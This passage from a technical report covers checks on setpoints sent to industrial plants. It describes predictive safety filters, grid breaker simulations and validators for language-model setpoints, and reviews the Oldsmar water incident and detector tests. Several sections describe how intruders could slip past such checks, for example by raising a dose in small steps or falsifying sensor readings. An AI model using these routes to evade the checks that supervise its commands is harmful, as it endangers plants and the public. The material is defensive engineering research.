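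Basenach also claims that no application on the digital side can harm the core control system. That is plausible for a program that crashes or floods the network, but it cannot be true of setpoints in general, because a connection that carries setpoints will carry a bad one if the operator approves it. ABB's *Bridging Expertise with Evolving Industry Needs* describes the product as aligned with the NAMUR Open Architecture but does not mention NE 178. Neither Basenach nor ABB's page lists the tests that a setpoint goes through or names a plant that accepts setpoints this way.

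Emerson's product for connecting its control system to outside software accepts no requests, so it has none to verify, though Emerson may sell request verification in some other form. Emerson's *DeltaV Edge Environment* (2026) describes a service that copies up to 300,000 plant values to a separate server, where analysis programs and an AI assistant can use them. Data travel only outward, and a hardware diode is available to enforce this. If an engineer wants to use a setpoint suggested by the assistant, someone has to enter it in the control system by hand, and the value goes through none of the six steps.

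## Simulating a command before executing it

In the strongest form of state check, a computer on site uses a model to predict how the plant would respond to a command, and lets the command through only if the predicted response stays within limits. Fixed rules, like those for the motor in HC10, miss any harmful command that no rule covers. With a model, engineers still have to specify the limits, but they no longer have to work out in advance which commands would break them.

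### A tank that fills too fast

Let *x*_k be the predicted condition of the plant after *k* steps, *a* the command and *f* the model. The model computes each condition from the previous one:

*x*_(k+1) = *f*(*x*_k, *a*)

The safe set *S* contains all conditions within the operating limits. The command passes if every condition from *x*_1 to *x*_N lies in *S* and the last one, *x*_N, also lies in a smaller set *S*_f, from which the fallback controller can keep the plant within limits indefinitely.

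An invented example illustrates the requirement about *x*_N, which is easy to overlook. A water tank must stay between 20 and 80 cm, and the level is now 50 cm. Consumers draw off 2 cm per minute. The inlet valve opens at once but closes slowly to avoid a pressure surge, so the inflow can fall by at most 1 cm per minute each minute. The model is *h*_(k+1) = *h*_k + *a* − 2, where *h* is the level and *a* the inflow, and the check covers the next five minutes.

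| Requested inflow | Level after 5 minutes | Peak if the fallback controller then closes the valve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm per minute | 70 cm | 70 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 76 cm | Pass |
| 7 cm per minute | 75 cm | 75 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 85 cm | Reject |

Neither request breaks the limit within five minutes. But if the tank took in 7 cm per minute for that long, nothing could then stop the level from rising above 80 cm.

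### Testing breaker commands on a model of the grid

Substations routinely receive commands to open circuit breakers, for instance before maintenance. When a breaker disconnects a line, the line's power shifts to other lines and may overload them. These lines can then disconnect too, and the failures can spread into a blackout. Whether a command is harmful therefore depends on the rest of the grid.

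*Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) describes software that reads the messages on a power grid's control network and ignores those that only ask for data. For the others, it runs a power-flow calculation, which uses the generation and demand at each bus (roughly, each substation) to work out the voltages and the load on every line. If any line would exceed its limit, the software treats the command as malicious.

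The equations are nonlinear, so the computer starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. The standard calculation starts with every voltage at its nominal value and continues until the error is below one part in a million. Lin and colleagues shortened it by starting from the grid's last known state, accepting an error of one part in a thousand, and limiting the number of rounds. For example, if a command opens three lines, and the standard calculation needs 3, 4 and 5 rounds for the loss of each line alone, the shortened one runs four rounds.

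The tests used standard grids with 24, 30 and 39 buses and a model of the Polish grid in summer 2004, with 2,736 buses. The simulated attacks changed generation and demand by up to 50%, opened lines, or did both. In the Polish grid, opening ten random lines rarely caused an overload, but opening three heavily loaded lines caused one more than 90% of the time. A fixed limit on the number of breakers per command would therefore be a poor substitute for calculating the command's effect.

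For the Polish grid, the standard calculation took about 600 milliseconds and the shortened one less than 200. The shortened version missed 0.01% of overloads on average. Its false-rejection rate was highest on the 30-bus grid, at 0.78%, and zero on the 39-bus and Polish grids. Engineers also use a linear approximation that needs only one round and is 10 to 100 times faster than the standard calculation, but it missed 20% of the overloads on the 30-bus grid.

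Lin and colleagues let a command execute while the calculation runs, because holding it back would mean intercepting every normal operation. The breaker opens, and if the command turns out to be malicious, the breaker closes again. Relays already reclose breakers this way after lightning strikes. They take up to 167 milliseconds to execute a command and usually wait 500 milliseconds before reclosing, so the calculation has 667 milliseconds. The standard version of the calculation would finish with only about 67 milliseconds to spare.

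Strictly speaking, this method undoes commands rather than checking them locally. It suits breakers, which can reclose before the damage spreads, but lowering a setpoint again does not undo the effects of overheating a reactor. When an optimizer sends setpoints every five minutes, there is plenty of time to finish the calculation before applying them.

### A fast calculation compared with a slow one

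The error rates measure how often the shortened calculation disagreed with the standard one. Both used the same grid data, line limits and measurements. If a technician had opened a line by hand but the grid data still showed it as closed, both calculations could approve a harmful command, and this would be counted as a correct result. The study does not measure how often the model differs from the real grid.

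The false-rejection rate also comes from simulated attacks rather than routine work. The simulated network traffic included about 2,600 commands a day that change something. If 0.78% of them caused false alarms, operators would face about 20 a day. After each one, an operator would have to switch off detection, send the command again and switch detection back on. An intruder could take advantage of the time when detection is off.

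Lin and colleagues trust the sensors but not the devices that pass on their readings. They put monitors in the substations to compare the original readings and commands with those seen at the control centre. The simulation runs at the control centre because no single substation has data for the whole grid. It predicts only the steady state that follows a command, so it cannot detect generators falling out of step with each other before the grid settles.

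### Safe for the equipment but badly timed

Some bad setpoints break no physical limit. Grid operators sometimes order solar plants to produce less at midday, when excess solar power pushes the price of electricity below zero. On a day with a positive price, the same order overloads no line but wastes electricity that someone would have paid for. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, points out that a simulation of physical safety might not reject it.

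Blakely's alternative compares each command with past ones. It finds the 25 commands that operators gave to similar devices under the most similar conditions, including voltage, time of day, price, demand and sunlight. If the new value is too far from their median, the check rejects it.

In a test that replayed recorded moments on two simulated local grids, the check refused 47.3% and 50.5% of solar cuts ordered at a positive price, compared with 18.5% and 16.0% when it had no information about conditions. In full attack runs, which tried only a few, mostly small cuts, it refused 3.9%. It also refused 1.28% of legitimate commands. Blakely did not run a physical simulation alongside the check, so the study does not measure how many of these commands a simulation would have let through.

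A simulation could predict costs as well as overloads. Someone would then have to decide how large a predicted loss justifies refusing a command. The site managers in the two commercial buildings found it hard to put this kind of trade-off into numbers.

### Filters that change an unsafe command

A check that can only accept or refuse a command wastes the useful part of a request that goes slightly too far. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, described in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), changes the command instead. At each step:

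1. The optimizer proposes a command *a*.
2. The filter looks for a plan of *N* moves that keeps the plant in *S* and ends in *S*_f. Among such plans, it picks the one whose first move *u* is closest to *a*, by minimizing (*u* − *a*)².
3. The plant carries out only the first move, and the filter stores the rest as a backup.
4. If the filter finds no valid plan at the next step, the plant carries out the next move of the backup.

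If the model is right and the plant starts with a valid plan, it will always have one. If the filter can't find a new plan, the plant follows the old one to *S*_f, where the fallback controller can take over.

Suppose the optimizer keeps requesting 7 cm per minute for the tank. The check in the table rejects this outright. The filter accepts it for four minutes, because after each minute the valve could still close in time. At 70 cm, another minute at 7 would lead to a peak of 85 cm, so the filter lowers the inflow to 6, then 5, 4, 3 and 2. The level rises to 74, 77, 79 and then 80 cm, where it stays. The tank receives most of the requested water but ends up exactly at its limit, with no room for error.

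Unlike clamping, a predictive filter tests the changed values together. For example, if *S* included a minimum gap between a chiller's two water temperatures, the filter would keep them at least that far apart.

### Setpoints from a language model

Language models can read alarms and operating procedures and propose a response, but nothing guarantees that the response is sensible. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes a related type of safety filter as the core mechanism for adjusting the models' commands before they reach the equipment. Most experiments so far use a simpler loop, in which a validator rejects a bad proposal and the language model tries again.

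*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) tested an early version of its framework on a small laboratory heater. A language model had to switch the heater off above 27°C and on below 25°C. A second agent checked each decision, and a third explained any mistake so that the first could correct it. Each test lasted 40 minutes.

| Language model | Correct at first | Correct after feedback | Time outside 25–27°C |
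|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 15.8 min |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 90.0% | 15.5 min |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 19.6 min |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 22.3 min |

Feedback improved the decisions, but the models with the most correct decisions kept the heater in range for the least time. One reason is that they were slow, with GPT-4 taking about 19 seconds per decision. Another is that the validator only checked whether a decision followed the switching rule and did not predict the temperature. The heater kept warming after it was switched off, so a correct decision could still come too late. The proposed design included a digital twin to predict the temperature, but this experiment did not use one.

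In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) then tested two heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. On the real heaters, the loop of proposals and corrections took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The temperatures changed in the meantime, so the language model was correcting decisions based on outdated temperatures. When the researchers replaced the heaters with a simulation, they paused it for 30 seconds per decision, whereas a real plant would keep running.

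The experiment also shows why the prediction should come from equations. Between 3 and 30 seconds into one forecast, the equations gave a temperature rise of about 0.5°C, while the language model predicted 3.7°C. The model had left out heat losses in some of its calculations. After a fixed number of attempts, the loop applied the best command available even if the validator had rejected it, so it was not a strict check. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a safer rule, in which the safety system takes over if no safe plan emerges in time.

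Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, trained a language model small enough to run on site. It matched an expert rule in 91.5% of 15,000 simulated heating and cooling decisions. A validator compared each decision with that rule and used the rule's answer if the model kept failing the check. Such a validator is very reliable, but a plant that already has a rule for every situation does not need the language model.

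### A thirty-minute forecast for a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports a stricter test. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set two purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, the check copied the column's current state, simulated 30 minutes under the new targets and compared the result with nine limits. If the forecast broke a limit, the column kept the last accepted targets and the check logged how far each quantity was from its limit.

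Without the check, the language model sometimes drifted from the required purity. At one operating point, the check reduced the worst accumulated purity error from 11.46 to 0.77, in units of mole fraction times minutes. A conventional predictive controller had an error of about 0.38. Because the check tested one proposal at a time, it missed the start of the drift and blocked only the later, more extreme proposals. A one-line change to the language model's instructions reduced the drift from six runs in ten to none.

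In a larger set of 250 runs, the check intervened 590 times. In 534 of these cases, the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit. If a product must be at least 99% pure and the target is also 99%, any forecast dip in purity violates the limit. This made one otherwise unproblematic operating point unusable, because the check blocked the first proposal. Rosenthal counts 318 of the corrected proposals as actively harmful, which suggests that up to 272 interventions, or 46%, were false rejections. The choice of target and limit caused these, so a more accurate model would not have prevented them.

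### Five ways to check the same proposals

When equipment has failed, refusing a good command can be as costly as accepting a bad one. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column with 20 combinations of faults, such as failed pumps. If the language model did nothing, the plant shut down in 18 of them, at an assumed cost of $399,000. Holding the last accepted setpoint, usually the least disruptive response, would often have led to a shutdown in these cases.

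The comparison covered five arrangements: no validation, a second language model as judge, a digital twin, fixed rules, and fixed rules combined with a forecast. The rules concerned, among other things, the evidence for an action and the agent's authority to take it. With three of the language models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B), the validated versions had 5 to 8 shutdowns and avoided $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss.

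Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the four models whose size is known, had 13 shutdowns without validation. Fixed rules reduced that to 7, but using a language model as judge increased it to 15, so a bad validator can be worse than none. In four scenarios, the condenser lost its cooling and no single action the researchers tested could have prevented a shutdown, so better validation would not have helped.

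Like Rosenthal's check, the digital twin in this experiment used the same equations as the simulated plant. That makes it easier to compare the validators fairly, but it leaves out the main way a simulation can fail in a real plant, which is that its equations don't match the plant's behavior.

### When the model is wrong

A predictive filter's guarantee holds only if the model, the measured state and the assumptions about outside disturbances are right. In the tank example, if consumption drops from 2 to 1 cm per minute just as the level reaches 70 cm, the level still rises by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cm, to 85 cm, even though the valve is already closing as fast as it can. If instead the level sensor reads 5 cm too low, the filter stops the rise at a reading of 80 cm, when the true level is 85 cm.

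Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make their filter fail. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, warn that controllers which satisfy every limit in theory may break some in a real grid, because models differ from the equipment and demand is uncertain. The household trial in Belgium was a small example of such a mismatch, since its safety layer relied on wrong figures for the batteries.

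The usual response is to add a safety margin. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) plans the backup so that it stays within limits despite a stated amount of uncertainty in the model. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) guarantees that the limits hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. For the tank, engineers might assume that consumption could fall to 1 cm per minute at any time. The filter would then start reducing the inflow at 60 cm instead of 70, even on days when consumption stays at 2 cm per minute. If a burst main forced the water company to shut off the outlet, consumption would fall to zero, which is outside the bound, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

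A wide bound causes false rejections, and a narrow one causes misses. Engineers have to choose the bound from experience or plant records, and both include few rare events.

Sometimes no safe plan exists. For this case, Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 version of the filter adds a calculation that allows limits to be broken at a penalty, so it always has a solution. The calculation steers the plant back to where the normal filter works. This shortens violations but does not prevent them, and the published demonstrations are numerical examples rather than plant trials.

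Another approach is to test each change on a model with deliberate errors. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) does this for machines that process long sheets of material as they move from one roll to another. A language model proposes adjustments to the controller. In simulation, each one must respect the limits, not make control worse, and still work when the model differs from the machine. The test is useful only if the deliberate errors resemble the real differences between the model and the machine.

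### A separate model for every plant

Most of these methods need a separate model for each case, which is Zhao and colleagues' objection to Azarmipour's digital twin. The ethylene optimizer at Daesan, for example, used 64,000 equations to describe one plant. Grid operators have an advantage because they already use power-flow models to study what would happen if a line failed.

Cooling plants seldom have a comparable model. Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, studied systems that send chilled water from one station to many buildings. The properties that a model would need are hard and expensive to measure, and the demand for cooling depends on what people do indoors. They instead trained an optimizer by trial and error in a simulation, with a safety layer that adjusted any command that would break a critical limit on electrical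 power. The safety layer did not protect room temperatures, which the optimizer only learned to disturb as little as possible.

Learning the model from plant records would save some of the engineering work. But the model's predictions may not depend on the actions it is supposed to evaluate, as was often the case with the early networks in the Trane trials. A learned model also needs new data after each repair or equipment change, when the old records are least useful.

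A plant with an optimizer already has a model of some kind, and reusing it to check setpoints would take little extra work, but the check would share the model's errors. A cruder model built separately might catch more of the optimizer's bad setpoints.

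## Oldsmar's water plant: a dosing setpoint of 11,100 parts per million

Some bad setpoints are so extreme that a fixed limit can catch them without any model of the plant. In February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setpoint at a drinking-water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. Officials announced that an intruder had tampered with the town's water, but later statements cast doubt on whether there was an intruder.

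In the official account, someone entered the value through a remote connection to the plant's computer, so it did not come from an optimizer. But a check on the number works the same way whether the source is an intruder, a careless employee or an optimizer with a software fault, because the controller receives the same 11,100 ppm in all three cases.

### The change and its reversal

Oldsmar has about 15,000 people. Its water plant opened in 2013 and can treat 2 million gallons of brackish groundwater a day, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). The plant adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to make the water less acidic. Chemistry World's *Florida drinking water plant hack briefly raised sodium hydroxide levels 100-fold* (2021) explains that slightly alkaline water dissolves less lead from old pipes. Tiny doses raise the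 pH to about 8.5, which is harmless, but much higher doses can cause burns.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) gives the sequence of events on 5 February. At 8:00 a.m. someone briefly connected remotely to the plant's computer, which caused no concern because supervisors often monitored the plant that way. At 1:30 p.m. an operator watched a remote user open several functions and raise the sodium hydroxide setting. The session lasted three to five minutes, and the operator immediately put the setting back. Sheriff Bob Gualtieri said at a press conference three days later that the setting had been raised from 100 to 11,100 ppm. ProPublica reported 1,100 ppm instead, probably by dropping a digit.

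Officials also said that other safeguards would have worked if the operator had missed the change. "We have pH alarms throughout the system," city manager Al Braithwaite told reporters (Connecticut Public, 2021). Plant officials estimated that the treated water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, a joint advisory with the FBI and other agencies, notes that staff corrected the dose before the plant's software detected the change and raised an alarm.

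### Doubts about the intruder

Four days after the event, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, suggested in *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021) that an authorized user might have made a typing error, meaning to change 100 to 110 or 111 but forgetting to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 over only the first digit of 100 does give 11100, but an intruder could have chosen the same number.

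In 2023 Braithwaite, who no longer worked for the city, called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* quotes Braithwaite as saying that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access, and that the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it.

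The FBI told CyberScoop only that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) goes further, reporting that the FBI found no evidence of a cyberattack. Neither statement rules out an attack, and the sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open. The joint advisory now begins with an account of unidentified actors gaining unauthorized access, then notes that the FBI could not confirm this. The security organization MITRE has marked its catalogue entry, *Oldsmar Treatment Plant Intrusion*, as deprecated.

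Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist, gives a third version in Control Global's *A tale of two cities water attacks*, in which someone with legitimate remote access mistyped the value. He cites no source for this. Braithwaite's version has no remote user, so even the remote connection is in dispute.

If a check had rejected the value, an employee who had mistyped it would have entered 111 and carried on, but an intruder might have tried smaller numbers until one passed.

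### What is known about the plant's limits

The public accounts agree that the operator's screen accepted 11,100 ppm. Idaho National Laboratory, working from public sources, explains that the screen offered a wide range of doses because the makeup of the groundwater varies. Officials have not published the controller's own maximum, if it had one, or the pH alarms' thresholds. It is also unclear whether the dosing pump sped up before the operator intervened.

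Control Global reports Weiss's inference that the software had a serious design flaw, because it accepted a value far beyond what the equipment could deliver. The pump's capacity is not public, but it is plausible that the equipment could not have delivered that dose. At the plant's full flow, a dose of 100 ppm uses about 0.76 tonnes of sodium hydroxide a day, and 11,100 ppm would use about 84 tonnes. A small town's pump and storage tank could hardly supply that much, so the water would have received less than the setpoint called for, though possibly still a harmful amount.

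CISA recommends such physical limits, including the size of the chemical pump and its reservoir, because they still work if an intruder takes over the control system. But a pump's size limits how much chemical it can add per minute, not the concentration in the water. A pump just large enough for 200 ppm at full flow can reach 800 ppm when the plant runs at a quarter of that flow.

Mark Montgomery, who directed a US government commission on cybersecurity, suggested to ProPublica that an intruder who could reach the dosing controls might also be able to alter the alarms. Officials called these safeguards redundant but did not say whether they ran on separate equipment.

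### Which checks would have stopped the value

A range check with any sensible maximum would have rejected 11,100 ppm. Dale Peterson's *It's Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) claims that the rule to repeat range checks in the PLC would certainly have prevented the command. This is a little too confident, because under the rule, the PLC enforces the range already programmed into the operator's screen. Oldsmar's screen accepted 11,100, so a PLC with the same range would have accepted it too. The engineers would have needed to choose a narrower range based on what they knew about the water and the pump.

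A rate limit would also have worked. Suppose the dose could rise by at most 1 ppm per minute. A controller that rejects faster changes would have stayed at 100 ppm. A controller that clamps them would have reached 105 ppm by the end of a five-minute session and taken more than seven days to reach 11,100. Decreases need a looser limit. If nobody noticed the bad request for 100 minutes, the clamped dose would reach 200 ppm, and the same limit on decreases would make the operator wait another 100 minutes to bring it back down.

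If the controller had stored the pump's capacity, it could have compared the requested dose with the water flow and calculated that the pump was too small to deliver it. Checking the request against the current pH is less reliable. A simple rule might forbid any increase when the pH is already near the top of its normal range. But if the pH were slightly low, some increase would be reasonable, and the rule would allow one of any size.

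To judge the size of a requested change, the controller has to predict the resulting pH. In pure water, 11,100 ppm of sodium hydroxide gives a pH of about 13.4, so even a crude prediction would have shown that the request was dangerous. The same calculation gives 11.4 for the normal dose of 100 ppm, which is too high because it ignores the acids in real water that neutralize much of the sodium hydroxide. Engineers would have to calibrate it before using it to judge ordinary changes.

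Oldsmar's pH alarms respond only after the chemical has entered the water, so they are not a local check in this sense. That was probably soon enough at Oldsmar, where the water took a day or more to reach customers, but it would be too late in a process that can do damage within minutes.

By the official account, the outcome at Oldsmar depended on an operator looking at the screen at the right moment. A second person checking the change would very likely have stopped a jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, although control-room experiments better show how people handle less obvious errors. The second person would need a separate device and login, because if both approvals appear on one screen, whoever controls that screen can give both. The IEC 62443 series of security standards requires systems to support dual approval only at the highest of its four security levels, and a small plant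 may have just one operator on shift.

### Checking values in the controller

IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), or IEC 62443-3-3, sets technical security requirements for industrial control systems, including one for input validation (SR 3.5). MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) lists SR 3.5 among the requirements that match its more detailed recommendation. Like the PLC rule, the recommendation calls for the field controller to enforce each input's operating range. It also allows the program to respond to an invalid value by entering a known safe state instead of substituting a safe value.

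IEC is revising the series to cover newer technology. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) gives interim guidance on internet-connected industrial devices and cloud services, the kind of connection a remote optimizer uses.

The twenty practices appeared in *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), four months after the events at Oldsmar, but the project began earlier. According to Dale Peterson, it grew out of a conference talk by Jake Brodsky, who had long worked at a water utility, and about 70 people helped write the list.

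Other practices besides the rule about range checks would also apply to a dosing system. One is to keep interlocks and alarm thresholds in the PLC, even if the operator's screen displays them, partly because changes to screen software usually get less scrutiny. This answers some of Montgomery's objection, provided the PLC does not accept new thresholds from the screen. Another is to limit timer values. The example given is an alarm that should sound after 1.3 seconds but may not sound at all if someone has set the delay to five minutes.

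The third is the plausibility check on measurements, which might compare the flow through a metered pump with the level in its tank. If Oldsmar's dosing pump had run far too fast, the sodium hydroxide tank would have emptied unusually quickly, even if the screen showed a normal dose.

### A dosing limit in pseudocode

The PLC would run the following rule each time a request arrives. All the limits are invented. Doses are in ppm, and `k` converts units.

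```
rising := request > dose
ok := request >= 50 AND request <= 200

IF rising THEN
    ok := ok AND request <= dose + 15
             AND minutes_since_rise >= 30
             AND ph_sensor_ok AND ph < 8.6

IF ok THEN
    dose := request
    IF rising THEN minutes_since_rise := 0
ELSE
    log the request and sound an alarm

pump_rate := MIN(k * dose * water_flow, pump_max)
```

If a request fails, the dose stays at the last accepted value. Resetting it to zero, as the PLC rule's valve example does, would stop the treatment and leave the water more likely to dissolve lead from pipes. The last line has to run continuously, because the water flow can change between requests.

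Suppose the current dose is 100 ppm and the last increase was more than 30 minutes ago.

| Request | Current pH | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 111 ppm | 8.3 | Accept |
| 111 ppm | 8.7 | Reject, because the pH is already high |
| 190 ppm | 8.3 | Reject, because the rise is too large |
| 11,100 ppm | 8.3 | Reject, because the request breaks the range and rise limits |
| 50 ppm | 8.3 | Accept |

The rule accepts 111 ppm, the change that WaterISAC thought someone might have intended. It also accepts a sudden cut to 50 ppm, so that an operator can reverse an overdose immediately. This means it could miss an underdose if the water needs the full dose.

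An intruder could raise the dose from 100 to 200 ppm in seven permitted steps over three hours. The pH condition should stop the increases sooner, but only if the sensor works and nobody has falsified its reading. The limits also have to be constants in the controller's program, because if the operator's screen can change them, anyone who controls the screen can raise the maximum and then the dose.

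False rejections are a more common problem. If the groundwater changed and needed 220 ppm, the rule would block the correct dose until an engineer edited the program. If this happened often, engineers would be tempted to set a very high maximum, which may be how Oldsmar, with its variable groundwater, came to have such a wide range. A maximum that depends on measurements of the incoming water might work better.

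### Altered settings at three Canadian sites

More recent tampering has had physical effects. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (October 2025) describes three incidents. At a water facility, someone changed pressure values, which degraded the community's service. On a farm, someone altered the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, creating conditions that could have become unsafe if nobody had caught them in time. At an oil and gas company, someone manipulated an automated tank gauge and set off false alarms.

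The alert gives neither the altered values nor the sites' own limits, so it doesn't show whether a range check failed, was missing or would have made no difference. Water pressure can be within the equipment's permitted range and still be too low for homes on a hill.

The tank gauge poses a different problem because state checks rely on gauge measurements. Under the dosing rule above, a false pH reading of 8.3 would allow further dose increases after the water had become too alkaline.

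## Test plants: how many false values detectors catch

We can't calculate a miss rate from Oldsmar or the Canadian sites because nobody knows how many other false values went unnoticed. In a test plant, researchers feed in the false values themselves, so they can count how many a detector catches. A detector is software that watches a plant's readings and raises an alarm when they don't fit normal operation. It usually reacts after a value has taken effect, while a local check, like the simulation of a command, runs before. But detectors use the same kinds of rules and models as state checks, and researchers have measured detectors' errors far more often.

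### Eleven days at a small waterworks in Singapore

Much of this research uses recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a test plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the plant and the first recording. SWaT purifies 5 gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration, ultraviolet light and reverse osmosis.

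In December 2015 the researchers emptied the tanks, started the plant and ran it continuously for 11 days. They left it alone for the first seven days and manipulated it 36 times during the last four. Of these manipulations, 26 changed a single sensor or actuator, and the other ten changed several or spanned several stages. A computer logged 51 sensors and actuators every second, producing 946,722 records. In one manipulation, the researchers switched off the pump that empties the raw-water tank and held the tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to make it overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to return to normal.

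The number of manipulations depends on the source. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page by iTrust, the research centre that runs the plant, lists 41. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) counts 35 events, because two of the 36 manipulations followed each other directly. A detector that finds 30 therefore has a detection rate of 73, 83 or 86%, depending on whether the total is 41, 36 or 35.

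### Rules from experts and rules from records

The simplest physical rules are ones such as "if the inlet valve is open, the inflow meter must show a flow", or "if water is coming in and none is going out, the level must rise". A more exact rule sets the change in level equal to the difference between inflow and outflow, divided by the tank's area. Refineries use the same kind of balance to detect gross errors.

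Writing such rules takes a lot of work. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group from Singapore's public water utility spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 rules that experts had already published for the plant, 14 of which were duplicates. They dropped 16 of the 49 distinct rules, about a third, because these raised too many false alarms, which left 33.

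Their own detector, GeCo, learns its equations from records of normal operation. For the raw-water tank it found

*h*_new = *h*_old + 0.192 · inflow − 0.197 · outflow + 0.009

where *h* is the level in millimetres and the time step is one second. An engineer can recognize this as the tank balance, with a small correction for noise. GeCo then adds up the prediction errors in a running total:

*S*_new = max(0, *S*_old + |*h*_measured − *h*_predicted| − *δ*)

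The allowance *δ* covers ordinary errors, so the total *S* stays near zero in normal operation. An alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold that GeCo derives from records of normal operation.

Suppose the meters show an inflow of 2.5 and an outflow of 2.0. The equation then predicts that the level will rise by about 0.1 mm per second. In one of the SWaT manipulations, the level reading rose by 1 mm per second, which would leave an error of 0.9 mm every second. With an invented allowance of 0.4 mm and a threshold of 5 mm, the total grows by 0.5 mm per second and the alarm sounds after 11 seconds.

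### Results at SWaT

Researchers usually score detectors second by second. Precision is the share of alarm seconds in which a manipulation was under way, and recall (one minus the miss rate) is the share of manipulated seconds in which the alarm was on. Wolsing and colleagues ran GeCo, the 33 expert rules and five earlier detectors on the same recording. They counted an alarm as false only if it was at least a minute away from any manipulation.

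| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | Manipulations found, of 36 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 33 written rules | 92.1% | 69.2% | 19 | 3 |
| GeCo | Equations learned from records | 94.8% | 79.0% | 31 | 4 |
| Invariant | Logical rules learned from records | 97.3% | 69.1% | 31 | 182 |
| SIMPLE | Four simple tests, such as minimum and maximum | 70.7% | 86.7% | 27 | 18 |
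| TABOR | Learned sequences of plant states | 81.5% | 74.7% | 20 | 27 |
| Seq2SeqNN | Neural network that predicts readings | 44.0% | 10.9% | 27 | 36 |
| PASAD | Comparison with earlier patterns | 32.4% | 71.5% | 16 | 14 |

The expert rules raised the fewest false alarms but found only 19 manipulations. GeCo found 12 more and raised one more false alarm. Its developers ran this comparison and adjusted two of its settings for each plant, which may have helped it. SIMPLE, the detector closest to a plain range check, had the highest recall. That is encouraging for plants that can't afford anything more elaborate, although SIMPLE raised 18 false alarms in four days, more than four a day.

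Seq2SeqNN found 27 manipulations, but its recall is only 10.9% because recall is measured over manipulated seconds and the detector missed the longest manipulation. That manipulation lasted 598 minutes, while all the others lasted less than 30. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) calculate in *SoK* that it makes up 63% of all manipulated seconds, so a detector that caught only this manipulation would have a recall of 63%.

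Invariant has the best precision in the table but also the most false alarms, about 45 a day. These alarms were short, so they added few seconds to the total. An operator would notice the number of interruptions more than their length. After plotting the alarms on a timeline, Lamberts and colleagues judged Invariant the least usable of the detectors they compared.

### The simulated Tennessee Eastman process

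Engineers have long used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, to test control methods. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) uses a simplified version in which gases react to form a liquid. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa, and above 3,000 kPa it may explode. Running close to that limit lowers costs, so an optimizer might raise the pressure.

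Cárdenas and colleagues fed in false readings for the production rate, the pressure and the gas composition. Their detector predicted each reading with a linear model and added up the errors as GeCo does. To choose the allowances, they ran the simulated plant 10,000 times, for 40 hours each, without manipulation.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Because this reactor takes at least ten hours to become unsafe, Cárdenas and colleagues could choose high thresholds. The detector then took up to a couple of hours to raise an alarm, and it raised no false alarms in 1,000 further runs, equivalent to four and a half years of operation. It missed some manipulations, and small deviations are harder to detect than large ones.

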